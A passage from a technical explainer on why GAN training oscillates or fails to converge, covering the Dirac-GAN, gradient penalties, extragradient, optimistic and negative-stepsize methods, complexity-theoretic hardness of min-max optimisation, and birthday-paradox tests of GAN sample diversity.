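because the two cross terms cancel. Each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²), which is always more than 1. With h = 0.1 the factor is about 1.005, and after 100 steps the distance has grown about 1.6-fold. A smaller learning rate only slows this down. With h = 0.01, the same amount of training takes 1,000 steps and the distance grows by 5%. In the limit of infinitely small steps, θ and ψ move round a perfect circle.

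Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The discriminator's slope increases, which pushes the generator's point towards 0. When θ reaches 0, the generated point and the real one coincide, so no slope separates them better than any other, and nothing flattens the discriminator. Its slope is steepest at that moment, so the point overshoots. On the other side, the slope gradually reverses and pushes the point back, and it overshoots again. With h = 0.1, one full cycle takes about 63 steps.

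These updates are simultaneous, because both use the old values of θ and ψ. Engineers often alternate instead, so that the discriminator's update uses the new θ. This removes the outward growth, but θ² + ψ² − hθψ now stays constant, so for any h below 2 training stays on a fixed ellipse around the solution. Extra discriminator updates do not help. Mescheder and colleagues calculated that five discriminator updates for each generator update have the same effect on stability as a learning rate √5 times as large.

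Replacing the linear loss with the one from the original GAN paper does not fix the problem, because simultaneous updates still move away from the solution at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested a "non-saturating" generator loss, which gives the generator stronger gradients early in training. With infinitely small steps, this version spirals towards the solution, but its distance from it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√time, so reaching half the distance takes four times as long. With simultaneous steps of any fixed size, it does not converge.

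### The eigenvalue test

The same calculation works for larger networks when training is close to a solution. Let v be the combined update direction, downhill for the generator and uphill for the discriminator. The Jacobian of v is a table of how fast each component of v changes with each parameter. Near the solution, this table determines how one step changes the parameters' displacement from the solution.

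The Jacobian's eigenvalues summarise this motion. Each has the form −a ± bi, where i is the square root of −1. The number a is the strength of the pull towards the solution, and b is the speed of rotation around it. A simultaneous step multiplies the corresponding part of the displacement by a factor of size

√((1 − ha)² + (hb)²)

Training converges locally if this factor is below 1 for every eigenvalue. That requires a to be positive and

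h < 2a / (a² + b²)

In a single network, one parameter affects another's slope exactly as much as the other affects its own. The Jacobian is therefore symmetric, which rules out rotation, so b is always zero and the condition becomes h < 2/a, the threshold in edge-of-stability theory. In a GAN, one network descends the loss while the other ascends it, so the effects between them have opposite signs and produce rotation. The Dirac-GAN with linear loss has eigenvalues ±i, which means rotation with no pull toward the equilibrium, so no learning rate satisfies the condition.

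Rotation also makes a weak pull a much bigger problem. Without rotation, a pull of 0.01 allows any learning rate up to 200. Adding rotation at a speed of 1 lowers that limit to 0.02, and weakening the pull to 0.0001 then lowers it to 0.0002.

### Why spread-out data help

Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved that a GAN with the original loss converges locally for small enough learning rates, under four assumptions. First, at the solution, the generator reproduces the data exactly and the discriminator scores all real data as zero. Second, the loss is curved at that point. Third, any small change that moves either network away from a solution has a measurable effect to second order. Fourth, every generator close to the solution produces samples over exactly the same region as the real data.

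In their proof, the pull toward the solution comes entirely from the discriminator. At the solution, the discriminator outputs zero everywhere, so all generators score equally well and nothing pulls the generator directly. But the curvature of the loss damps any change in the discriminator's scores on real data, and the rotation carries this damping over to the generator.

The friction exists only if changing the discriminator changes its scores on real data. In the Dirac-GAN, the score on real data never changes, because the only real point is x = 0 and its score is ψ·0 = 0 for every slope ψ. The example also breaks the last assumption, since any nearby generator produces a point that is not in the data.

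Instance noise, which is random noise added to both the real and the generated points, makes the effect of spread measurable. For noise with standard deviation σ and the original loss, the formula in Mescheder and colleagues gives a pull of σ²/4. If σ is below about 1.4, the eigenvalue test requires a learning rate h < 2σ². This allows learning rates up to 0.02 when σ = 0.1, but only up to 0.0002 when σ = 0.01.

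Images are much more like the Dirac-GAN than like spread-out data. A colour photograph of 1024 × 1024 pixels is about three million numbers, and almost any random choice of those numbers looks like static. Photographs of faces therefore lie on, or very near, a thin surface within the space of possible images. The discriminator's slope along this surface meets friction because it affects the scores of real photographs, but its slope at right angles to the surface doesn't affect those scores and so meets none. As a result, a generator whose images are slightly off the surface gets pushed back and forth across it, just as θ does across 0. If the photographs lie near the surface rather than exactly on it, there is some friction in this direction too, but it may be so weak that training settles only with an impractically small learning rate.

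### Friction from a gradient penalty

Mescheder and colleagues add the missing friction directly, with a gradient penalty. This is an extra cost that keeps the discriminator's output from changing steeply as its input changes. In the Dirac-GAN, the steepness is ψ and the penalty is (γ/2)ψ², where γ is its strength. The generator's update stays the same, and the discriminator's becomes

new ψ = ψ + h(θ − γψ)

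With the linear loss, the eigenvalues are −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1). For γ = 1 they are −0.5 ± 0.87i. With h = 0.1, each step now multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by about 0.954 on average. After 100 steps, the distance shrinks to about 1% of its starting value, whereas previously it grew 1.6-fold.

Too strong a penalty slows convergence. The rotation disappears at γ = 2, and above that value the penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator gets only a small gradient. With γ = 10 and a start at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, about 37% of the distance to the equilibrium remains after the same 100 steps.

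For a full-sized GAN, Mescheder and colleagues proposed two versions:

R1 = (γ/2) × average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over real data
R2 = (γ/2) × average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over generated data

Here ‖∇D(x)‖ is the steepness of the discriminator at x. Both penalties are zero-centred, meaning they pull this steepness towards zero. R3GAN, a more recent design, uses both.

Training with either penalty provably converges locally, even if the data lie on a thin surface. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any small departure from them, and that the gradients are exact. Local convergence also requires training to start close to the equilibrium, which an engineer has no way to arrange.

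In experiments, R1 worked far from any known solution. Mescheder and colleagues trained one GAN on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet and another on celebrity faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels. Training was stable with R1, but without a penalty it soon ended in mode collapse, in which the generator fails to produce whole kinds of images found in the data.

### Which GAN methods converge

Mescheder and colleagues compiled the local convergence results for nine methods. "Yes" means that local convergence has been proved under suitable assumptions, and "no" means that the method can fail to converge.

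| Method | Spread-out data | Data on a thin surface |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, no penalty | Yes | No |
| Wasserstein GAN | No | No |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) | No | No |
| DRAGAN (a penalty that is not zero-centred) | Yes | No |
| Instance noise | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus optimisation | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier zero-centred penalty, with extra weighting | Yes | Yes |
| R1 | Yes | Yes |
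| R2 | Yes | Yes |

Consensus optimisation penalises the size of both networks' gradients. On the Dirac-GAN, this damps the motion of both θ and ψ. But it can also make training settle at new points that are not solutions.

The Wasserstein GAN does worst in the table, although Arjovsky and colleagues designed it in 2017 to fix the original loss, which can jump or become infinite when real and generated data do not overlap. It uses a linear loss and caps the discriminator's steepness, so the measured difference between real and generated data changes smoothly. Training converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, but in practice engineers run only a fixed number of discriminator updates.

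On the Dirac-GAN with a cap of 1, the best slope is 1 when θ is positive and −1 when θ is negative. The slope would have to jump between these values whenever θ crosses zero, but the gradients near the solution are too small to make it do so. The cap has no effect there, so the updates are still θ − hψ and ψ + hθ, and the distance from the solution grows. Spreading out the data does not fix this, because a linear loss has no curvature to damp the circling. Nagarajan and Kolter found an example with data spread evenly between −1 and 1 in which the Wasserstein GAN circles forever, while the original GAN converges.

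WGAN-GP replaces the cap with a penalty that pulls the steepness towards a fixed positive value, usually 1. But the Dirac-GAN's solution has steepness 0. Near that solution, with h = 0.1 and a penalty of strength 1, every step moves ψ by about 0.1, so training cannot settle.

WGAN-GP can still be useful. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that others had used it successfully, and that more careful discriminator training might make it converge. A generator that keeps circling close to the data can also produce good images. When they compared five training methods on four two-dimensional datasets, R1 and R2 did only slightly better than WGAN-GP or training with no penalty. WGAN-GP and unpenalized training often settled too, but at a different kind of solution, where the discriminator is not flat around the data. The Dirac-GAN proves that GAN training can fail to converge, but it doesn't establish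 how often this happens.

### Changing the update instead of the loss

Other remedies leave the objective alone and calculate the step differently. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, goes back, and uses those gradients for the real step. For the objective θψ this gives

new θ = θ − h(ψ + hθ)
new ψ = ψ + h(θ − hψ)

The new terms, −h²θ and −h²ψ, pull both parameters towards zero. With h = 0.1, 100 steps reduce their distance from zero to 61% of its starting value. Each step needs two gradient calculations.

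Optimistic methods save the second calculation by using the previous gradient to anticipate the next one:

new θ = θ − 2hψ + h × (previous ψ)
new ψ = ψ + 2hθ − h × (previous θ)

The result after 100 steps is almost the same. Both methods are slower here than the gradient penalty because their pull is proportional to h² rather than h. But they work with larger steps. With h = 0.5, the extragradient method reduces the distance to 0.003% of its starting value in 100 steps, whereas plain simultaneous updates increase it about 70,000-fold.

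*Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that optimistic updates end up within some distance of a solution, depending on the learning rate, in bilinear problems, where the objective (such as θψ) is linear in each side's parameters when the other side's are fixed. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthened this to exponentially fast convergence to the exact solution, provided that both sides have the same number of parameters and the matrix that couples them is invertible. Both results apply to the final parameters, whereas older theorems often covered only the average over the whole run. That average is useful when the parameters circle the solution, because the average of the points on a circle is its centre. But in a deep network, averaging many good settings of the weights may not give a good setting.

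*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) goes beyond bilinear problems to a class called coherent problems. Roughly, a problem is coherent if the plain update never points away from the solution. In the Dirac-GAN with linear loss, the update points at right angles to the direction of the solution. Adding an extra gradient step guarantees convergence in every coherent problem, while the plain method is guaranteed to converge only if its update points at least partly towards the solution. The theorem covers some problems that are not convex in one set of parameters and concave in the other, but applying it to a deep GAN would require showing that the GAN's objective is coherent.

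### Steps in the wrong direction

Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, kept the plain update and changed only the learning rates. Let α be the learning rate for θ and β the one for ψ. Each step on θψ multiplies the area of any patch of starting points by 1 + αβ. If training converged from everywhere, the patch would have to shrink to nothing, but it grows when both learning rates are positive and stays the same size when either is zero. Training can therefore converge from everywhere only if some learning rates are negative, so that one of the parameters sometimes moves against its own objective.

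Their method for bilinear problems pairs two such steps. In the first, θ moves forwards and ψ backwards:

θ′ = θ − hψ
ψ′ = ψ − hθ

In the second, θ moves backwards and ψ forwards:

θ″ = θ′ + hψ′ = (1 − h²)θ
ψ″ = ψ′ + hθ′ = (1 − h²)ψ

The rotation cancels, leaving a small movement towards the solution. Shugart and Altschuler compare this with parallel parking, where a car moves sideways by driving forwards and backwards. With h = 0.1, about 61% of the original distance to the solution remains after 100 steps, as with the extragradient method. With h = 1, two steps reach the solution exactly.

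In larger bilinear problems, some parameters interact more strongly than others, so no single learning rate h suits them all. If the strongest interaction is 100 times the weakest, the extragradient and optimistic methods need a number of steps proportional to the square of that ratio, 10,000. Shugart and Altschuler reduced this to the ratio itself, 100, by carefully varying the learning rate from step to step, and proved that no method that uses only gradients can do better in the worst case.

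They also proved convergence for quadratic problems and for all smooth convex-concave problems, where the objective is convex in the parameters trained to lower it and concave in those trained to raise it. For general convex-concave problems, equal forward and backward steps can cancel completely, so they use a schedule with some net forward movement. This guarantee applies to the best point of the run, whereas the extragradient and optimistic methods have similar guarantees for the last point.

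GANs fall outside this class even in very simple cases. Nagarajan and Kolter note that with a linear generator, a linear discriminator and the original loss, the objective is concave in the generator's parameters, not convex as the class requires. The same is true of the Dirac-GAN. The extragradient method still converges there if it starts near the solution, where the objective is almost θψ, but the theorem that guarantees convergence from any starting point does not apply. Shugart and Altschuler leave the non-convex case largely open, and computational hardness results limit what any algorithm could guarantee in that case. Shugart and Altschuler also expect negative steps to be sensitive to errors in the gradient, because the method relies on two large movements cancelling almost exactly. Training on small batches introduces such errors.

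### Damping from control theory

Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, borrowed a remedy from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. They describe training as continuous motion and add friction, a braking force proportional to each parameter's speed, and a second force that links the two networks. Their theorem covers any objective with continuous second derivatives that stay below some bound C near the solution. If the friction coefficient is greater than 2C, the parameters' speed falls exponentially.

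They conclude that the solution is stable, but the theorem shows only that the parameters stop moving, not that they stop at the solution. For the Dirac-GAN with linear loss, C is 1, so the friction must be greater than 2. Suppose the friction is 3, the linking force is zero, and the parameters start at the speed of ordinary training. The equations of motion then show that the parameters come to rest at about 95% of their original distance from the solution.

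The algorithm that Luo and colleagues tested also differs from the system in the theorem. It multiplies each network's gradient by 1 minus the friction and adds a small multiple of the other network's gradient. A friction of 3 would reverse both networks' own gradients, but the image experiments used a friction of at most 0.1. Luo and colleagues leave the stability of training in separate steps to future work.

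Their experimental results are better than this theory suggests. They added the method to StyleGAN2-ada, an established image generator, and trained it for seven days on each of three datasets. They measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. The best settings reduced it from 3.37 to 2.91 on CIFAR-10, from 10.48 to 8.18 on photographs of cats, and from 7.81 to 5.46 on faces. On CIFAR-10, the score also varied much less during the last day of training. The comparison somewhat favors the method because it uses the best of nine settings on each dataset but only a single baseline. On CIFAR-10, one of the nine settings did worse than the baseline.

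## Could a better algorithm guarantee convergence?

Extragradient steps, optimistic updates and negative learning rates have convergence guarantees, but only for special classes of problems, such as bilinear or convex-concave ones. Results since 2020, most of them from 2026, show that no method using only function values and gradients can converge in a reasonable time on every smooth min-max problem. No other method can either, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

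### What counts as a solution

Complexity theorists describe a min-max problem as a game in which one player chooses the numbers x to lower f(x, y) and the other chooses the numbers y to raise it. An exact solution is a pair (x, y) at which neither player can do better by changing only its own numbers.

There may be no pair of choices in which each player's choice is best given the other's. Suppose one player chooses x to minimize f = (x − y)² and the other chooses y to maximize it, with x and y between 0 and 1. The first player can always lower the value to zero by moving x onto y, but the second can then raise it by moving y away, so no such pair exists. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that deciding whether a game has an approximate global solution of this kind is NP-hard, which makes an efficient method very unlikely.

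They therefore studied a weaker target, the approximate local min-max point. A pair (x\*, y\*) qualifies if

f(x\*, y\*) < f(x, y\*) + ε for every permitted x within distance δ of x\*
f(x\*, y\*) > f(x\*, y) − ε for every permitted y within distance δ of y\*

In other words, neither player can gain ε or more by a move of length δ or less. In the example, x = y = 0.5 meets this condition for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, because y's best move of at most that length gains only 0.05² = 0.0025.

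If δ is tiny, every point qualifies, because f cannot change by ε over so short a distance. If δ spans the whole domain, the problem is global again. The interesting values of δ lie between these extremes and below √(2ε/L), where L is the smoothness constant. (In the example L is 4, so the limit is about 0.07.) In this range, finding a solution is equivalent to finding a point that a step of gradient descent-ascent barely moves. Such a step goes downhill in x and uphill in y, then returns to the nearest permitted point if it has left the permitted region. Brouwer's theorem states that any continuous map from a box to itself leaves at least one point exactly where it was, so a solution always exists.

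### A solution that exists but is hard to find

Brouwer's theorem gives no quick way to find the fixed point. PPAD is a class of problems like this one, where a solution must exist but may be hard to find. Its standard example, End-of-the-Line, involves a huge set of dots joined by arrows. Each dot has at most one arrow in and at most one out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. One dot is known to start a line. That line must end somewhere, and the task is to find its end or either end of another line.

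A short program gives the neighbours of any dot, but there is no map of all the dots. If each dot's name is 100 bits long, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ dots. A computer following a billion arrows per second might need 40 trillion years to reach the end.

A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also give an efficient method for every problem in PPAD, including End-of-the-Line. Nobody has found an efficient method for any PPAD-hard problem or proved that none exists. The hardness results therefore include the condition "unless PPAD = P", where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size.

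### Why minimisation is easier

When there is only one loss to lower, the loss itself measures progress. On a loss with smoothness L, convex or not, a gradient step with learning rate 1/L lowers the loss by at least g²/(2L), where g is the length of the gradient. As long as g stays above ε, every step lowers the loss by at least ε²/(2L). If the loss starts at most B above its lowest possible value, there can be at most 2LB/ε² such steps. With L = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, gradient descent finds a nearly flat point within 2,000 steps, however many parameters there are.

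In a game, no quantity has to keep falling. Take f = 1 − x − y + 2xy on the unit square and let the players take turns, each moving to the better corner:

| Move | Corner (x, y) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 1 |
| x moves to lower f | (1, 0) | 0 |
| y moves to raise f | (1, 1) | 1 |
| x moves to lower f | (0, 1) | 0 |
| y moves to raise f | (0, 0) | 1 |

Every move helps the player that makes it, but the game returns to where it began, like the circles of the Dirac-GAN. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that this cannot happen if both players are lowering the same function, because its value would have to end lower than it started. In minimisation, the value also shows how far a point lies along a path of improving moves. In a game, the same few values can repeat along an extremely long path, so there is little way to tell from the value at one point how much of the path is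 left. This makes it possible to hide an End-of-the-Line path inside a smooth game.

### The first hardness proof and its limitation

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local min-max point is PPAD-hard, even if L, 1/ε and the steepness of f grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, d.

They also proved a lower bound that holds whether or not PPAD equals P. If an algorithm can learn about f only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points, the number of queries must, in the worst case, grow exponentially in at least one of d, 1/ε, L and the steepness. The proof builds on a 1989 result by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis that finding a Brouwer fixed point can take exponentially many queries.

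Both proofs are limited because they restrict x and y jointly, so the permitted values of x depend on y. The construction works only while x and y are close together, which the joint constraint ensures. GAN training has no such constraint, because the generator's permitted weights do not depend on the discriminator's.

Joint constraints can make a min-max problem hard by themselves. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves that even bilinear games are PPAD-hard when the two players face different joint constraints. Without joint constraints, the extragradient method solves bilinear games easily. The 2020 result therefore left open whether min-max problems without joint constraints are hard.

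### When each player chooses freely

Bernasconi and Castiglioni answered this question in February 2026 by proving, in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, that the problem is still PPAD-hard when each player can set each of its numbers anywhere between 0 and 1 and neither player's choices restrict the other's.

The proof could not use imitation, the standard trick for encoding a fixed-point problem in a game. When the players have separate goals, we can reward the first for bringing x close to F(y) and the second for bringing y close to x. If both succeed, x = F(x), so x is a fixed point of F. In a min-max game, the players' goals are exact opposites, so if one gains when x and y come together, the other gains when they move apart.

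Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore let x and y separate, and used the distance between them to carry information. They started from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-hard problem about a network of logic gates with feedback loops. The task is to find values for all the nodes that are consistent with every gate. In the game, each node has a block of x-numbers and a block of y-numbers. Blocks that are far apart represent the value 1, and blocks that are close together represent 0. Pure-Circuit tolerates undefined values in between. The objective has the form

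f(x, y) = sum over nodes q of s(q)·H(q) + weighted squared distances

Here s(q) is the value node q should have, calculated from the nodes that feed into it. H(q) is a function of q's own blocks that pushes them apart when s(q) = 1 and has no effect when s(q) = 0.

Moving the blocks of node q also affects every gate that q feeds into, and this feedback adds an unwanted force of unknown strength Δ. Bernasconi and Castiglioni give every node n copies of its blocks and weight the squared distance differently in each copy, from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each weight is a guess at −Δ, and in some copies the guess is close enough to cancel the force almost completely. This works because Δ grows only about as fast as log n, while the range of guesses grows in proportion to n.

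No choice of H can always keep the blocks apart. By Brouwer's theorem, any H of the required form has at least one resting point where the two blocks coincide, so a node that should be 1 could end up as 0. The proof cannot remove these unwanted solutions, so it makes them hard to find by building H from a second PPAD-hard problem, LinVI. This problem asks for a resting point in a box under a force that varies linearly with position. If a node that should be 1 fails to separate its blocks, the position of one of its copies solves LinVI.

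Every solution of the game therefore gives a solution to either Pure-Circuit or LinVI. Bernasconi and Castiglioni derive both problems from the same End-of-the-Line puzzle, so an efficient min-max algorithm would solve that puzzle in either case.

### Simpler objectives and smaller games

Pure-Circuit comes with a full description of its gates, so an algorithm has nothing to query, and the February proof therefore gave no lower bound on queries. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate whose behaviour an algorithm can discover only by querying. The resulting bound holds even for an algorithm with unlimited computing time between queries. The paper also sets out the easier cases, which the table compares for players that choose independently.

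| Problem | Target | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Convex-concave game | Global solution | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| Minimising a smooth loss | Stationary point | Proportional to 1/ε² |
| Game concave in y but not convex in x | Local solution | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| General smooth game | Stationary point | Exponential in d or 1/ε |

A stationary point of a game is one where, judging by the gradients, neither player has a permitted move worth making. Such a point need not be a good solution, so finding one is a modest target, but the last row shows that even this can be out of reach.

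The hard objectives in these proofs were elaborate, so simple formulas might still have been easy. In June, two groups independently proved that min-max optimization is PPAD-hard even for quadratic polynomials. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds even when the polynomial has no squared terms and each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) also proves PPAD-hardness for games between two teams of two players. With one player on each side, such a game can be solved efficiently by linear programming.

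All these games need many variables. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) cuts the number to one per player. It proves that any deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries at least proportional to 1/√ε, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy raises this minimum tenfold. This is much milder than an exponential bound, and a simple grid search over the square needs only about 1/ε² queries. The paper also proves that the problem is hard for CLS, a smaller class than PPAD. But finding a very precise stationary point of an ordinary loss is hard for CLS too, so this result does not show that two-variable games are harder than minimisation.

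A result from November concerns stability rather than computing time. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) constructs a quadratic game with three numbers per player. The game's stationary points form a closed loop of six straight edges, plus one separate point. The paper proves that no continuous update rule can leave all these points fixed and also bring every starting point close to them within the same number of steps. The reason is similar to why a rubber disc cannot shrink onto its rim without tearing if the rim stays still. The theorem covers gradient descent-ascent, extragradient steps, optimistic updates and momentum.

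However, ordinary minimisation can fail the same test. If a loss has two valleys, gradient descent can take arbitrarily long to leave the ridge between them when it starts close enough to the top. Soleymani and colleagues also note that their theorem does not cover random or discontinuous methods, or methods that settle on one chosen solution. The theorem rules out one strong kind of guarantee, but it does not show that training must fail.

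### What the hardness results mean for practice

The exponential query bound applies to the optimisers engineers train networks with, because these optimisers use only values and gradients. No new update rule with the same restriction can be efficient on every smooth game. The query bound would not apply to an algorithm that also used the formula for f, but the problem would still be PPAD-hard.

These are worst-case results, though, so a single family of hard games is enough to prove them, and none of the theorems is about the objective of a GAN or of adversarial training. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's proof also uses enormous games, with more than 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) copies per node, and requires an ε below 10⁻⁴². A more efficient proof could presumably use smaller games and a larger ε. But it is still an open question whether finding a solution remains hard at the fixed, moderate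 accuracy an engineer would care about.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni present computational hardness as a more fundamental reason why GANs are hard to train. Their theorem makes this explanation possible but does not prove it. Training can also fail on easy problems. The Dirac-GAN has an obvious solution, but its training does not converge unless a gradient penalty is added, and other failed training runs may have equally simple causes.

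### A convergence proof for wide networks

If no method works for every game, researchers can still try to prove convergence for games with helpful structure. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis did this in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) for games between two neural networks, each with one hidden layer. They believe their result is the first such guarantee of global convergence.

Their main assumption is hidden convexity. The objective may be complicated as a function of the weights, but it must be simple as a function of the networks' outputs F and G:

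objective = A(F) + B(F, G) − C(G)

A and C are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and B is bilinear. The toy loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has the same kind of hidden convexity.

Hidden convexity helps only if the weights can move the outputs in every direction. The toy network loses this ability at (0, 0), where small changes to either weight alone leave the output at zero. As long as both players' networks keep this ability, any point where both players' gradients are zero is a solution, and alternating gradient steps converge exponentially fast.

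The rest of the proof shows that the networks keep this ability. As in the proof for a single wide network, it relies on the weights staying close to their random starting values. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis bound the total length of the path that training takes, using a weighted sum of two gaps that measure how far the players are from a solution. This sum falls at every step, so it serves the same purpose as the loss in minimisation. If the networks are wide enough, the path is very probably too short for either of them to lose the ability.

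The required width grows in proportion to n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d here is the number of inputs to the network. For MNIST, with 60,000 examples of 784 pixels each, that is about 280 billion hidden units, before constants and logarithmic factors. Comparable proofs for minimisation need a width proportional only to n. The proof also uses very different learning rates for the two networks. If the objective has smoothness 10 and the constant that measures how strongly its gradients point towards a solution is 1, the maximising network's rate is 0.1 and the minimising network's is 1,800 times smaller.

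The theorem also assumes that a solution exists, the activation function is smooth, and the training inputs are sufficiently varied. The starting weights must be random with a suitably small spread. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that their conditions also place the starting point "mildly close" to a solution, so the guarantee is less global than it first appears. In practice, engineers usually train much deeper networks of moderate width.

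The proof shows that some neural games avoid the worst case, but it does not yet cover standard GANs, which made min-max training famous and are among the applications that motivate the work. A standard GAN does not fit the formula because the generator's output is the discriminator's input. The objective therefore contains D(G(z)), which is generally not bilinear in the outputs of the two networks. The original GAN objective also has no separate strongly convex term for the generator.

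## When GAN training looks successful, has the generator learned the data?

If GAN training settles and the discriminator can no longer distinguish generated samples from real ones, the generator still may not have learned the distribution of the data. In an ideal GAN it would have, but a real GAN has a discriminator of limited size and a finite training set.

### The ideal result

The 2014 proof by Goodfellow and colleagues has two steps. The first is to hold the generator fixed and find the best discriminator. If real samples have density p_data(x) at a point x and generated samples have density p_g(x), the best output there is

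D\*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Where real samples are three times as common as generated ones, for example, D\* is 0.75. The second step is to put D\* back into the GAN objective, which becomes

−log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two distributions are. It is zero only if they are identical, and it reaches its maximum, log 2, if they do not overlap. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly.

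The proof allows any discriminator and uses the true densities, which nobody knows in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues knew that mode collapse was a risk and called it "the Helvetica scenario".

### What generalisation means for a GAN

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked what a finite GAN can learn. Training only ever compares a sample of real data with a sample of generated data. They say that a measure of distance d generalises if, with high probability,

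|d(real distribution, generated distribution) − d(real sample, generated sample)| ≤ ε

for samples whose size grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance both fail this test. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The counterexample is an ordinary Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, scaled so that a typical point is at distance 1 from the centre. Two random points then lie in almost perpendicular directions from the centre, so they are about 1.41 apart. With 1,000 dimensions, a new point would almost certainly be more than 1.1 away from each of a billion earlier points.

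This causes two opposite errors. If the generator is perfect, the true Wasserstein distance is zero, but the distance between the two samples is above 1. If the generator has memorised the training set, the distance between the samples is close to zero, but the true distance is above 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is just as misleading, because a finite set of points and a smooth distribution count as not overlapping.

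A real GAN uses a weaker measure, which Arora and colleagues call the neural net distance. In its simplest form it is

max over D: |average of D on real data − average of D on generated data|

where D ranges only over discriminators with a given design and p parameters. This distance does generalise, with a number of samples roughly proportional to p (more exactly, to p log p / ε²). For any single discriminator, the average over a large sample is close to the true average. Discriminators with almost the same parameters give almost the same outputs, so the proof only has to check a finite grid of them. The size of the grid grows exponentially with p, but the probability that a sample misleads any one discriminator shrinks exponentially with the sample size. A sample slightly larger than p is therefore enough for all of them together.

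### How few images can fool a discriminator

The same theorem implies that a generator can appear successful while producing only a limited set of images. If a generator produces only about p log p / ε² images drawn from the real distribution, each equally often, no discriminator with p parameters can distinguish it from the full distribution by more than ε, however varied the real data are. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the size of the discriminator. Searching for copied training images might not reveal the problem either, because the generator's images could be a fresh sample that is not in the training set.

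For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.4 billion images, times an unknown constant. That is too many for the theorem to predict severe mode collapse. The theorem shows only that such a generator exists, not that training finds it.

A second result makes fooling the discriminator even weaker evidence that the generator has learned the data. If networks with p parameters can produce any single image, then for a fixed error tolerance ε, a generator with roughly p² parameters can fool every discriminator with p parameters, whatever the data.

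### The birthday-paradox test

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) used the birthday paradox to test whether real GANs have this problem. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. More generally, about √N draws from N equally likely possibilities will probably contain a duplicate. If batches of s generated images often contain duplicates, the generator can probably produce only about s² distinct images.

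The test is to generate a batch of faces, have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and look for duplicates among them. Arora and Zhang repeated this for GANs trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. For DCGAN, a standard design, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, and batches of 640 contained one 90% of the time. This suggests that the generator could produce about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set held. If all faces were equally likely, an exact calculation from the batch size of 400 would give about 115,000. However, the generator had not simply memorised the photographs.

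The results varied widely. ALI, a GAN with an extra network that maps images back to noise, needed batches of about 1,000 faces before duplicates appeared, which suggests it can produce about a million distinct faces. A different GAN, trained on CIFAR-10, produced duplicates in batches of 50 for cars and frogs, and 500 for aeroplanes. That suggests about 2,500 distinct images each of cars and frogs, and 250,000 of aeroplanes, compared with 6,000 real images per class. When Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes, the estimated variety rose almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This roughly matches the theory, but they describe it as a crude first test.

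The test has several weaknesses:

- A GAN's output varies continuously, so exact duplicates practically never occur. A person has to decide which near-duplicates count.
- Uneven probabilities distort the estimate. If a single image had a probability of 10%, a batch of 20 would contain it at least twice about 61% of the time, even if the generator could also produce billions of others. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness is itself a failure.
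- Blurry images make the test inconclusive. It did not work for variational autoencoders, an older kind of generative model, or for GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms.

The headline figure also changed in the 2018 conference version of the study, for which the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) gives estimates of 640,000 and one million. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) describes the later results as showing several times more modes than training examples. The claim that GANs produce less variety than their training sets is therefore doubtful. The broader claim, that they produce far less variety than real faces have, still holds in both versions. In *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), the GAN researcher Augustus Odena considered the experimental evidence for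 it good.

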